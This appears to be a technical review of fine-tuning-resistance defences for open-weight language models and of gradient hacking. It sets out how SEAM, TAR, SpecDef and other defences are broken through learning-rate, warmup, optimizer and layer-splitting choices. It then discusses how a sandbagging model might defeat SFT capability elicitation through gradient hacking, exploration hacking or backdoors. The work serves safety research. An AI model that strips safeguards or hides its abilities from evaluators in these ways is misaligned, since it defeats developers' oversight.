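| Requests | Undefended | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13%, 86% | 2%, 73% | 5%, 28% |
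| AdvBench | 5%, 99% | 0%, 96% | 4%, 62% |
| HarmBench | 7%, 98% | 1%, 93% | 29%, 38% |

TAR's starting rate on HarmBench, already 29%, is an exception to the summary. Its results under attack are also uncertain. Kuo and colleagues report success rates of both 33% and 77% on HarmBench for the same search with the first method. In a separate comparison on BeaverTails, which used a different program to judge the answers, the first method succeeded against TAR 83% of the time rather than 26%.

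These rates favour the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the first method worked. A single version chosen in advance still succeeded against SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but on only 8% of HarmBench requests. One such change lowered SEAM's MMLU score from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the model remained useful to the attacker.

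*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 study, found the same weakness in a different group of models. It tested an ordinary open-weight model, one given safety training from the start, and one with a self-destructing safeguard. Attacks through prompts and internal representations substantially increased harmful answers. The study recommends that developers test prompts, representations and weights separately before release.

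### Masking, or a threat the defences never addressed

One of the 2018 warning signs of gradient masking was that gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones. The training-free results look like a clear case of this. If a small edit to the weights makes a model comply with harmful requests, a harmful version must lie close to the released one. If fine-tuning cannot find that version, something must be misdirecting the optimizer.

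But the undefended model shows the same sign. Kuo and colleagues compared fine-tuning with the first training-free method on BeaverTails:

| | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | After the training-free attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77% | 99% | 22 points |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% | 25 points |
| TAR | 50% | 83% | 33 points |

The undefended model's difference of about 22 points needs another explanation, because nobody had tried to mask its gradients. The fine-tuning attack used a single group of settings, and only a tenth of its examples were harmful, so it was probably far from the strongest available. SEAM's difference is almost the same as the undefended model's, and ordinary fine-tuning worked nearly as well on both, which is evidence that SEAM is weak rather than masked. TAR's larger difference is compatible with some masking, but a search over fine-tuning settings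 might remove that difference.

The absence of this sign does not show that resistance is genuine either. In the table from Che and colleagues, no attack using prompts, deleted weights or perturbed activations raised the TAR biology score above 36%. Yet Qi and colleagues had largely restored the knowledge in a TAR biology model by fine-tuning it with ordinary gradients and a longer warmup. A training-free attack can therefore fail even when a model's gradients are misleading.

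The more likely explanation for the refusal models is that their defences never addressed this threat. Developers trained these models to keep refusing after fine-tuning but left most of the underlying knowledge in place. Kuo and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Neither method can teach a model new facts, so their success also rules out missing knowledge as the reason these defences resisted fine-tuning.

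If a defence fails because its training left out a type of attack, developers can try adding that attack to the training. Kuo and colleagues did this with a procedure that simulates the first training-free attack and trains the model to withstand it. Applied to the undefended Llama model, the procedure lowered that attack's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded 77% of the time. Combining the procedure with TAR gave success rates of 67% for the training-free attack and 43% for fine-tuning.

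## February 2026: resistance explained as slow convergence

By early 2026, researchers had broken many defences but had no general explanation of why fine-tuning sometimes failed against them. Rosati and colleagues proposed one in February. They treated resistance as slower optimization and asked how much a developer can slow it. Their analysis is based on curvature, which can either mislead an optimizer or slow it down.

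### Two effects of curvature

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is ½Lw², with L = 10⁶. The best value is w = 0. The gradient is Lw, so one step of plain gradient descent gives

w ← w − ηLw = (1 − ηL)w

With a learning rate η of 2 × 10⁻⁵, ηL is 20 and every step multiplies the error by −19. The weight jumps back and forth across the minimum, and after ten steps the error is about 6 trillion times larger. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, ηL is 1 and the first step lands exactly on the minimum. Steepness alone therefore hinders only an attacker who uses the wrong learning rate, which makes it a case of gradient masking.

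Suppose the model has two weights, u and v, and the loss is ½(Lu² + v²), with L = 10⁶. Each step multiplies u by 1 − ηL and v by 1 − η. To keep u from growing, the attacker needs a learning rate η below 2/L, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. Then v loses less than two millionths of its value per step, so shrinking it by a factor of e (about 2.7) takes at least half a million steps. No learning rate avoids this delay, so the resistance here is slowed convergence. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 10⁶, is the condition number, κ.

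A different method can still be fast. If the attacker rescales u to U = 1,000u, the loss becomes ½(U² + v²), and gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 minimizes it in one step. Even without rescaling, a well-tuned method with momentum needs only about √κ, or a thousand, steps.

AdamW's division by gradient size does much of this rescaling automatically, so u and v move by similar amounts. But it treats each weight separately, which fails when the steep direction involves several weights at once. Suppose the two weights are p and q, and the loss is

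¼(L(p + q)² + (p − q)²)

This is the same valley turned by 45 degrees. Both gradients are now almost entirely the term ½L(p + q). AdamW divides them by nearly the same number, so it moves p and q together and hardly changes p − q, which still has to shrink. This kind of curvature appears in the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. These entries describe how changing one weight affects another weight's gradient.

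### Curvature and the number of steps

Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow fine-tuning. A developer could leave the model in a poor local minimum, as Henderson and colleagues had hoped to do with MLAC, but such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and random noise can carry an optimizer out of them. The developer could also move the weights far from those the attacker wants. However, a pre-trained model usually starts close to good solutions for new tasks, and attempts to increase this distance have not worked well. The remaining option is to increase curvature.

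In their analysis, L stands for the fastest rate at which the gradient can change anywhere, which is at least the largest singular value of the Hessian. For plain gradient descent, the number of steps that guarantees a gradient no larger than ε is

k = (L‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ* for the solution. Nesterov's accelerated method has the best worst-case guarantee of any method that uses only gradients. On a bowl-shaped loss, it comes within ε of the lowest loss after

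k = √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

steps. Making L 100 times larger multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by about 10.

Both formulas give an upper bound on the number of steps the attacker needs. A larger L raises that bound but doesn't prove that training will be slow. For example, gradient descent can minimise the loss ½Lw² in one step even when L is a million. The claim that higher curvature stops real fine-tuning therefore needs experimental evidence.

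A developer who wants to raise curvature also needs a way to control it, since nobody can compute the full Hessian of a model with billions of weights. Rosati and colleagues found a way through the weight matrices. Consider a network that multiplies its input x by three weights in turn, so that its output is cbax. The second derivative with respect to a and c is bx, so a larger middle weight means higher curvature for the other two. In a real network a, b and c are matrices, and their singular values measure how strongly they stretch their inputs in different directions. If part of the Hessian is a product ABC in which B is a weight matrix, then

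σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) σ₁(B) σ(C) cos θ₁ cos θ₂

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value, and the two cosines measure the alignment between the directions that the matrices stretch. If two of these directions being compared are perpendicular, their cosine is zero and the formula gives no information. In tests on tiny three-layer networks with σ₁(B) set to 1,000, the right-hand side averaged 309 and the actual curvature averaged 580.

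The formula describes the curvature of the network's output. It also applies to the curvature of the loss while the model still fits the attacker's data badly, but another term can dominate when the model is close to a good fit.

### SpecDef: the same outputs with higher curvature

Spectral Deformation (SpecDef) uses this link between weights and curvature. It multiplies the largest singular values of a weight matrix by a number α, then inserts a layer that divides them by α, so the model's outputs stay the same. For example, with single weights and α = 10,000, a layer that multiplies by 2 becomes one that multiplies by 20,000, followed by one that multiplies by 1/10,000.

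It responds very differently to training. For an input of 1, the correct output is 2. Changing the small weight by 2 × 10⁻⁵ shifts the output by 0.4, a fifth of its value, while the same change to the large weight shifts the output by only 2 × 10⁻⁹. A learning rate low enough for the small weight therefore leaves the large one almost unchanged.

In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues modified the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Even with α set to one billion, scores on four general tests changed by no more than one percentage point. The method needs no training, and modifying ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

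They tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B in which ELM, an unlearning method, had suppressed biology knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised this model's WMDP-Bio score above 60% within about 120 steps at each of five learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. With α at 10,000, every run at every rate diverged, usually within the first 10 steps. In the test of protecting refusals, every run diverged at all five rates only when α was raised to one million.

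Rosati and colleagues counted a run as diverged, and stopped it, once the model's perplexity on ordinary text had doubled. The experiments therefore show sudden failure rather than slow learning, and they cannot show whether a model would have recovered from an early spike. The experiments also left out learning rates below 10⁻⁶, at which the unprotected models learned too little in 510 steps.

An experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion did test learning rates much lower than the usual one. Another method first removed the model's ability to imitate Van Gogh, and the attack then used LoRA to restore it. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, SpecDef with an α of 10,000 made the images 44% less similar to the original imitations than the unprotected model's images were, on one of three measures. At 10⁻⁶, they were about 8% more similar, so the protection had disappeared. An α of one million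 protected the model at both rates. The moderate rise in curvature from the smaller α had mainly changed which learning rate worked for the attack, as in the example with one weight.

SpecDef slows all training, including legitimate fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues suggest it mainly for settings without a deliberate attacker, where a user might remove a safeguard by accident.

### Ten earlier defences at five learning rates

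To compare earlier defences, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned publicly released models on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on 255 others. Each run used AdamW and batches of six, with a learning rate that rose over the first tenth of the steps and then fell steadily. A run ended when the score passed 60% or after 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps needed to pass 60% over three runs, or the final score where the runs did not pass it. It omits the fifth learning rate, 8 × 10⁻⁶, where the results were close to those at 10⁻⁵.

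| Model | Starting score | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 25% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 47% after 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 34% | 50% after 510 | 63 | 40 | 30 |
| NPO | 28% | 51% after 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
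| NPO-SAM (NPO trained to resist relearning) | 28% | 46% after 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 44% after 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 41% | Not tested | Not tested | 48% after 510 | 126 |

The averages of 300 for circuit breaking and 223 for gradient difference each include at least one run that never reached 60%.

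Every defence failed at some ordinary learning rate. TAR looked the strongest of the Llama models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where its score barely moved. At 10⁻⁵, its score passed 60% in 66 steps, compared with 20 steps for the undefended model.

The attack at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ may have failed because the run was too short, rather than because of masking. If the schedule was set for 510 steps, the learning rates over the whole run add up to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. This sum is a rough guide to how far the weights can move. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the TAR model passed 60% once the sum had reached 4.0 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, while the undefended model needed only 3 to 7 × 10⁻⁵. In this test, the TAR model behaves as if it needs roughly ten times as much movement to learn the same thing, which is slowed convergence. The score had risen only two points when the 10⁻⁶ run ended, and it is unclear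 whether a longer run would have worked.

The trap that Qi and colleagues avoided with a longer warmup does not appear in these runs, probably because the learning rate rose slowly in all of them. With a peak of 10⁻⁵ and 51 steps of warmup, the learning rates over the first 30 steps add up to 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as in Qi and colleagues' successful schedule. The TAR model therefore seems to have had both kinds of resistance, a trap for attacks that start too fast and a modest slowdown for those that avoid it.

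A score above 60% does not necessarily mean a model has recovered lost knowledge. The undefended model started at 48%, far below its score of about 70% in other studies, so the first few steps probably taught it how to handle this version of the test. Fine-tuning on WMDP questions can also teach a model to guess better, for example by picking the longest option.

This matters most for the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. It isn't a Llama model, and it started at 41%, closer to the target than any other defended model. Its unfiltered counterpart learned only at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or above, so there are no results for lower rates. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, the filtered model passed 60% after 126 steps, or about 756 training questions. Those questions could supply facts needed for the test only where the training and test questions overlap. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better guessing,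 so the result is little evidence of how quickly an attacker could teach the model the missing biology.

### Optimizers that take curvature into account

If high curvature slows AdamW, an attacker could switch to an optimizer that corrects for it. Rosati and colleagues tried three such optimizers. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight separately (the diagonal of the Hessian) and take shorter steps where it is high. Muon works on whole matrices, making all the singular values of an update roughly equal so that no single direction dominates.

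None of these optimizers defeated SpecDef at high values of α. Every Sophia run diverged at an α of 1,000, and every AdaHessian run diverged at 10,000. Muon did best, but all its runs diverged at 100,000. With α at 1,000, Muon at its highest learning rate passed 60% in an average of 140 steps, faster than the 316 it needed without SpecDef. A small α can speed up training because it makes the gradients larger without making the steps unstable.

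A toy problem, small enough that the whole Hessian can be computed, suggests why. Rosati and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate points on two intertwined spirals. After SpecDef, the sharpest curvature was in the off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian, which link weights in different layers. AdamW, Sophia and AdaHessian rescale each weight separately, so they do not correct for this curvature, just as AdamW does not in the rotated valley. With Adam, the best learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and accuracy fell from 81% to 65%.

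They also tried Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian, and argue that SpecDef slows it by making the Hessian change quickly. The toy problem is weak evidence for this, because Newton's method scored about 62% both before and after SpecDef.

At its lowest learning rate, Sophia brought models with each of six earlier defences past 60% in 36 to 86 steps, compared with 26 for the undefended model. AdaHessian defeated five of the six defences. Muon was much slower, but it was also slow on the undefended model.

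Rosati and colleagues conclude that curvature-aware optimizers undo earlier defences very easily, but their results for TAR are mixed. Its score never rose above about 30% with Muon or AdaHessian. With AdaHessian, every TAR run diverged at all three learning rates, while the undefended model trained normally at the same rates. These failures suggest that training is unusually unstable around TAR's released weights, but TAR is not secure, since both AdamW and Sophia succeeded against it.

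### Why the earlier defences resisted at all

Rosati and colleagues also asked whether the earlier defences worked by raising curvature. They compared the singular values of the defended models' weight matrices with those of the original Llama model and found almost no difference. None of the defended models had a singular value above about 15, whereas SpecDef multiplies some singular values by thousands.

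The paper proposes instead that these defences make the loss flat for the attacker's data. On this account, the signals inside the network line up with directions that the weight matrices barely stretch, so changing the weights has little effect on the loss. The attacker cannot fix this by raising the learning rate, because other directions are still steep. In runs where RepNoise, NPO and gradient difference resisted fine-tuning, the gradient became small and the loss stopped changing.

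Rosati and colleagues tested this idea by applying a mild form of SpecDef, with an α of 10, to 20 layers of each defended model. This sharpens flat directions without making training diverge. The RepNoise model had previously resisted fine-tuning for all 510 steps, but the altered version passed 60% after 26. The altered RMU model took 23 steps to pass 60%, and the altered NPO model took 73.

These results are less striking when compared with the learning-rate table. The results without the change match those at 10⁻⁶, so the attack probably used that rate. Raising the rate alone to 5 × 10⁻⁶ brought RepNoise and RMU past 60% in 40 steps and NPO in 66. The mild SpecDef also cut the number of steps the undefended model needed from 100 to 20. It may therefore have worked much like a higher learning rate, which would overcome flatness but also help any model trained with too low a rate.

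TAR was again an exception. Its average after the change was only 51%, and at least one run diverged. The flatness account fits TAR poorly, since Qi and colleagues had found very large gradients at the start of training. TAR's ordinary singular values do not rule out high curvature, because the formula shows that large singular values can produce it, not that they are the only cause. Rosati and colleagues did not measure the Hessians of the defended language models.

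Rosati and colleagues also considered whether the defences worked by making gradients noisy, as some image defences had in 2018. Larger batches average out such noise, but they did little to weaken most of the Llama defences. They helped against the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which passed 60% in around 200 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, after failing to do so in 510 steps with smaller batches. Rosati and colleagues suggest that this model's gradients may be obfuscated. A simpler explanation is that the larger batches gave the attacker more training. If each step averaged ten batches of 16, the successful attack processed about 32,000 examples, compared with 3,060 in the failed one.

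### What an informed attacker can undo

The second half of Rosati and colleagues' theory sets a limit on defences like SpecDef. An attacker can replace a weight matrix whose largest singular value is M with k matrices in a row, none with a singular value above M^(1/k), just as multiplying by 100 three times is the same as multiplying by a million. This adds at most (k − 1)n layers to a network with n weight matrices. The outputs stay the same, but the extreme singular values are gone, so ordinary learning rates can work again.

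The model grows in proportion to k, the number of matrices the attacker needs in place of each original one, but k grows only with the logarithm of M. To double k, the defender has to square M, for example from a million to a trillion.

Rosati and colleagues found this pattern when they modified one layer of the Llama model with different values of α, then added layers as an attacker would. One extra layer was enough at an α of 10⁵, two at 10⁶ and three at 10⁹ for the model to pass 60% on WMDP-Bio in 30 to 130 steps.

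In a harder test, they modified every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small model trained to refuse harmful requests. To restore fast training, they had to make the modified model about 4 times larger when α was 100,000 and about 10 times larger when it was 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Someone fine-tuning a model of this size could easily manage that, but the same multiple would be a serious expense for a very large model.

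A further theorem is meant to show that no refinement of the defence can avoid the attack. It assumes that inputs have a limited size and that the functions between layers do not amplify their inputs. Under these conditions, changing the data or those functions can raise curvature only up to a fixed limit, so raising it without limit requires changing the weights. Rosati and colleagues conclude that they have proved convergence-rate control cannot provide security guarantees for open-weight models.

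The conclusion is convincing for SpecDef and similar defences, but the theorems do not support it for every defence that slows training. A developer needs only enough curvature to exhaust a realistic attacker's budget. That could come from many moderate singular values acting together, or from flatness on particular data. The earlier defences have ordinary singular values, so the attack would have no extreme ones to split up. Rosati and colleagues say that their framework does not rule out these defences as a class.

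The theorem about splitting matrices is also about singular values. Lowering them allows a better guarantee on the number of training steps but does not ensure that training is fast. Long chains of added layers can also make gradients explode because the layers' effects multiply, as Rosati and colleagues saw when they split every layer of SmolLM2. Their evidence that the attack restores fast training is therefore experimental, and for the 8-billion-parameter model it covers one modified layer and one learning rate.

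The calculation overestimates the work needed to attack SpecDef as published. Nothing separates the inserted layer from the original one, so an attacker who notices it can multiply the two matrices to recover the original weights. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not try to hide the inserted layer, because the more general attack would work anyway.

### Slowing only the harmful task

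SpecDef makes all fine-tuning harder, but an open-weight developer usually wants to block one kind and allow the rest. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) had already studied this selective aim in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. They call a model immunized if the condition number is much higher for a harmful task but no higher for another task, and the model performs about as well on that other task as before.

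Their theory covers a simple attack. The model turns inputs into features using a matrix θ, and the attacker leaves θ alone and trains only a linear classifier on top. With a squared-error loss, the Hessian for this training is θᵀKθ, where K describes how the attacker's inputs vary. Gradient descent then satisfies

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

where wₜ stands for the classifier's weights after t steps and w* for the best ones.

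An example with two features shows how the same model can converge quickly on one task and slowly on another. Suppose K is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1 for the ordinary task and 1 and 100 for the harmful one. Both condition numbers are 100. If θ makes the second feature ten times larger, its entry grows by a factor of 100 in both tasks. The ordinary task then has entries 100 and 100 and a condition number of 1, while the harmful task has entries 1 and 10,000 and a condition number of 10,000. If both tasks had the same K, no θ could help one and hinder the other. Zheng and colleagues prove that selective immunization depends on this kind of difference between the two datasets. This seriously limits selective immunization in biology, where harmful and harmless texts have much in common.

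Their algorithm adds two terms to ordinary training, one that raises the harmful task's condition number and one that lowers the other task's. On house-price data, the harmful task's condition number rose 19-fold and the other task's fell to about a twentieth of its original value. The harmful task converged more slowly, and a badly chosen learning rate cannot explain this because they measured convergence with exact line search, which picks the best step size at every step.

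It would hardly stop an attacker, though. Ordinary statistics software can compute the exact solution for a linear classifier with a squared-error loss, without gradient descent. The house-price data has only 79 input features, so this takes almost no time. The attacker could also rescale the features, as in the example with u and v.

The effect was smaller on deep image classifiers, which the theory does not cover. The harmful task was recognising car models, and the condition number rose 2.4-fold for a ResNet18 network and 7.9-fold for a vision transformer. Accuracy on the original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4% for the ResNet18 and rose slightly for the transformer. If training time grew in proportion to the condition number, an attack on the ResNet18 would take 2.4 times as long. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who fine-tune the whole network.

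A high condition number does not guarantee even slow convergence. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the inequality only limits how slow training can be, so a high κ is necessary for slow convergence but not sufficient. For instance, the loss ½(Lu² + v²) with L = 10⁶ has a κ of one million everywhere, but a run that starts at v = 0 can finish in one step.

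Nguyen and colleagues derive a bound in the other direction. For plain gradient descent at a stable learning rate, the loss that remains after t steps is at least

(1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ × (initial excess loss) − (a weighted sum of squared gradients along the way)

A high κ keeps the first part large, and small gradients keep the second part small. The two work together because steep directions prevent the attacker from raising the learning rate, so each step achieves little on a plateau, where the gradient is small.

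Their method, BECON, trains the model with two terms. The first penalises any drop in the harmful loss after a single small step along its gradient. The second raises the condition number, which the method estimates from the gradients of small groups of harmful examples. It does this by making the largest of these gradients larger and the smallest smaller. The two terms conflict unless the large gradients cancel out across the groups. Nguyen and colleagues report that BECON makes language models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning and to relearning after unlearning, while largely preserving their usefulness.

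The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent, and neither assumption holds for the usual attack on a language model. With AdamW, a small gradient does not necessarily produce a small step. A plateau around the released weights could also be gradient masking. Defensive distillation made the gradient vanish in much the same way, but adversarial examples still existed close to the original inputs.

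## What the failures imply about gradient hacking

So far, developers have tried to make models hard to fine-tune, but some AI safety researchers worry that a model could do the same for its own purposes. Evan Hubinger described this possibility in an October 2019 post called *Gradient hacking*. Training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a model (or part of one) that pursues its own aim, and the mesa-optimizer might then influence its training so that the updates preserve that aim. Others use the term more broadly for any model that chooses its outputs so that the updates suit its aims.

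A gradient hacker would need weights that training can't change in the way the developer wants. No model can succeed if such weights don't exist, but a developer who managed to make some would at least show that they can. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises an earlier attempt to build a gradient hacker by hand in a real model. The participants found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

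### The argument from TAR's failure

On 11 March 2026, Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute and co-authors published *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a post that uses tamper resistance as evidence. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on a fixed set of examples, as the attacks on TAR did. Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model may be hiding.

In their scenario, a developer will deploy a model only if it lacks certain dangerous abilities. The model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly on the tests so that it will be deployed. To check for this, the developer fine-tunes it on correct answers to some of the questions, then tests it on other questions of the same kind. The model can keep its abilities hidden only if its starting weights make this fine-tuning fail.

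The argument then runs as follows:

1. TAR optimizes a model's weights directly for resistance to fine-tuning, and its developers control the optimizer and the data.
2. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning can still consistently undo that resistance.
3. Either no weights resist fine-tuning, or such weights exist and TAR cannot find them.
4. A gradient hacker has fewer means of changing the weights than TAR's developers have.
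5. Gradient hacking against SFT should therefore be hard for current models.

Griffin and colleagues doubt that anyone will prove that resistant weights do not exist, but their argument rests only on the failure to find them. They conclude that gradient hacking is hard in itself, which is a stronger claim than saying that ordinary training is unlikely to produce it by chance.

### Whether a model has fewer means than a developer

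The fourth step depends on the developer being able to do more than the model. A model can affect at most its activations and outputs, much as a person can act only through thoughts and movements. A developer can change both of these, as well as the weights and the training procedure. This is true whichever part of the network one counts as the agent, since the developer can choose to work through the same part.

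According to *Circumventing interpretability* (2022), a model would need at least an approximate picture of its own weights, and of how changes to them would change its thinking, to hack its gradients. It would also have to know which outputs produce the errors that lead to the desired gradients, and do all this without damaging its ability to continue. *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that a model may have no access to its own weights, and suggests testing the skill by giving a model some weights to modify.

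*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls the abilities needed for gradient hacking "understudied". It describes gradient hacking as highly unlikely in models that can't yet reason at length without writing anything down, and proposes a test in which evaluators instruct a model to resist fine-tuning. A model could deliberately fail that test to hide its abilities. The argument that models are unable to gradient hack also stops holding once they can reason at length without writing anything down, and the paper identifies no test that would replace it.

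The fourth step's claim about means is convincing, but the argument also requires TAR to be good at finding resistant weights. TAR simulated attacks of only 64 steps and ignored curvature when computing its outer gradient, so a better method could easily find more resistant weights. Griffin and colleagues concede that tamper-resistance methods may not be very good yet, though they regard meta-learning as a major advantage for the developer. They also assume the model is about as capable as a human, since a far more capable one might make better use of fewer means.

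Griffin and colleagues also caution that a mesa-optimizer might emerge early in training, whereas developers usually apply tamper resistance to a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* intervened in pretraining and got much more durable resistance, but Griffin and colleagues don't think that filtering data is a plausible way to create a mesa-optimizer. A simpler reason to set that result aside is that a filtered model does badly after fine-tuning because it lacks the knowledge, so a developer who concludes that it is ignorant is right. A gradient hacker has to keep the ability it conceals, so its only options are gradient masking and slowed convergence.

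### Replies about reversibility and reinforcement learning

One commenter gave a theoretical argument for the post's view. Some researchers conjecture that SGD with suitable settings approximates Bayesian learning, in which evidence shifts the probabilities of competing hypotheses. Suitable counterevidence can reverse any such shift, and a model undergoing SFT does not control the training data that serves as evidence. The commenter called this an intuition that falls short of a proof.

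Another commenter doubted that real training is reversible. SGD with momentum resembles a physical system that loses energy to friction, so a model might settle into a state that training can't undo, as a cooling liquid settles into a crystal. Even perfect reversibility would guarantee only that some amount of counterevidence is enough, and that amount could require more examples and training steps than a developer has.

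The first commenter also wrote that gradient hacking is well established as possible in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model produces its own attempts at a task and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. Someone asked in reply whether this meant exploration hacking, a different idea, and reported that one attempt to elicit it had not worked very well. The first commenter cited EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, agreed that most of these cases would count as exploration hacking, and clarified that "possible" did not mean easy or within the reach of current models.

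*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically altering its exploration during RL to influence the result. In GRPO, a common RL method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, the rewards provide no signal. A model that never produces a good answer therefore gives RL nothing to reinforce, however accurate the gradients are. A model can't withhold good answers in this way under SFT, because the developer supplies them.

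In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to write faulty code whenever a task contained a certain trigger. It passed about 65% of the tests without the trigger and about 20% with it. In the most thoroughly trained version, accuracy on triggered tasks stayed flat during RL, but about 100 steps of SFT on good solutions from a smaller model raised it to the normal level. In another experiment, a model answered WMDP-Bio questions with a search tool and deliberately did worse when it saw a tag marking an evaluation. RL lowered its accuracy on tagged questions further, but ten steps of SFT raised it from 80% to 98%.

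Resistance to RL therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to SFT. This supports the post less than it may seem to, because Jang and colleagues trained their models to underperform but did not train them to withstand SFT. They also used complete demonstrations of the correct behaviour, and acknowledge that developers may not have these for the abilities that worry them most.

Two replies suggested that RL could still interfere with later SFT. A model might use exploration hacking to reach a state that further training fails to change, or it might acquire a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. If the developer doesn't know the trigger, SFT may not remove the backdoor, because the training data never sets the behaviour off. This can happen even if the gradients are not misleading. In the post's scenario, the developer trains and tests on the same kind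 of question, so a behaviour that the training questions don't trigger would not appear in the test either.

### What SFT elicitation would still leave open

Griffin replied that this narrow case is worth settling because some safety-critical tests have known right answers, so developers can use SFT on them. He and colleagues had recently published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for using an untrusted model as a monitor. The argument relied on SFT to put an upper limit on how well a model can recognise itself, and ruling out gradient hacking was a "missing piece".

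SFT can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* mentions that a model may do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, and that SFT may need more examples than the developer has. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that SFT on the tested task was the most effective way to expose hidden abilities, but warns that demonstrations from another model could disrupt a reasoning model's own style of thinking. When developers can't check answers on a task, they have to train on other tasks and hope that the effect carries over. A model could then perform well on tasks where it suspects training and keep sandbagging on the rest. So even if gradient hacking were proven impossible, a model's ability could still exceed its score after SFT.

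### One training run or every possible one

Fine-tuning can undo TAR, and the post concludes from this that TAR cannot find resistant weights. That inference depends on who chooses the training run, which neither the post nor the replies discuss.

Masking fails as a security measure because someone attacking an open-weight model can try any optimizer and settings, and needs to succeed only once. It could still hide an ability from a capability test, where the model has to withstand only the runs that the developer actually carries out. TAR's biology model scored 25% on WMDP-Bio, no better than guessing, after 500 steps of AdamW at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. A developer who ran only that test would conclude that the model lacked the knowledge, yet other ordinary settings brought its score above 60%.

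| | Attacker on an open-weight model | Developer testing for a hidden ability |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs that must fail | Every run the attacker can afford | Only the runs the developer chooses |
| Evidence that success is possible | The undefended model's score | Often none, since this is what the test is meant to find out |
| Response to a broken model | Change the settings and start again | The same, if the developer looks at more than the score |

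The second row favours the model. Qi and colleagues knew that Llama had scored 71% before the defence, so they had good reason to continue after an attack failed. A developer who doesn't know what a new model can do may conclude from the first failure that the model lacks the capability.

Other considerations favour the developer. When TAR was attacked, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps and the model lost much of its general knowledge, which anyone watching the run would notice. The natural response is to lower the learning rate or lengthen the warmup, and those changes defeated TAR. A less noticeable failure would be more dangerous. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, TAR's score rose only from 29% to 31% in 510 steps, which looks much like a lack of knowledge. But the same learning rate recovered hidden knowledge in a Llama model treated with ELM, whose score rose from 20% to just above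 60% in 120 steps. A developer who trained a comparable model in the same way could have noticed the difference.

The model would also have to predict roughly which fine-tuning run it would face. TAR's developers simulated six attacks on the biology model, and its resistance failed at a tenth of the lower of the two learning rates they had used. To be deployed, the model would also have to remain useful. TAR's biology model could hardly solve school mathematics problems any more, and a developer would be unlikely to deploy a model with that kind of damage.

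A developer can remove most of the model's advantage by searching over settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, and keeping the highest score. The model then has to withstand nearly everything an outside attacker would try. The post's argument is much stronger when developers use this kind of elicitation than when they do a single run with standard settings.

### Two claims about existence

"Fine-tune resistant weights exist" can mean two things:

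> For a given training run, there are useful weights whose hidden ability survives that run.

> There are useful weights whose hidden ability survives every training run within a stated budget.

Even if the statement about a given run is true whichever run is chosen, the statement about every run does not follow from it. On the earlier loss ½Lw², plain gradient descent from any nonzero starting point diverges whenever L is greater than 2/η, so for every learning rate η there is a curvature L that makes training diverge. But no single curvature does this for all learning rates, because η = 1/L reaches the minimum in one step.

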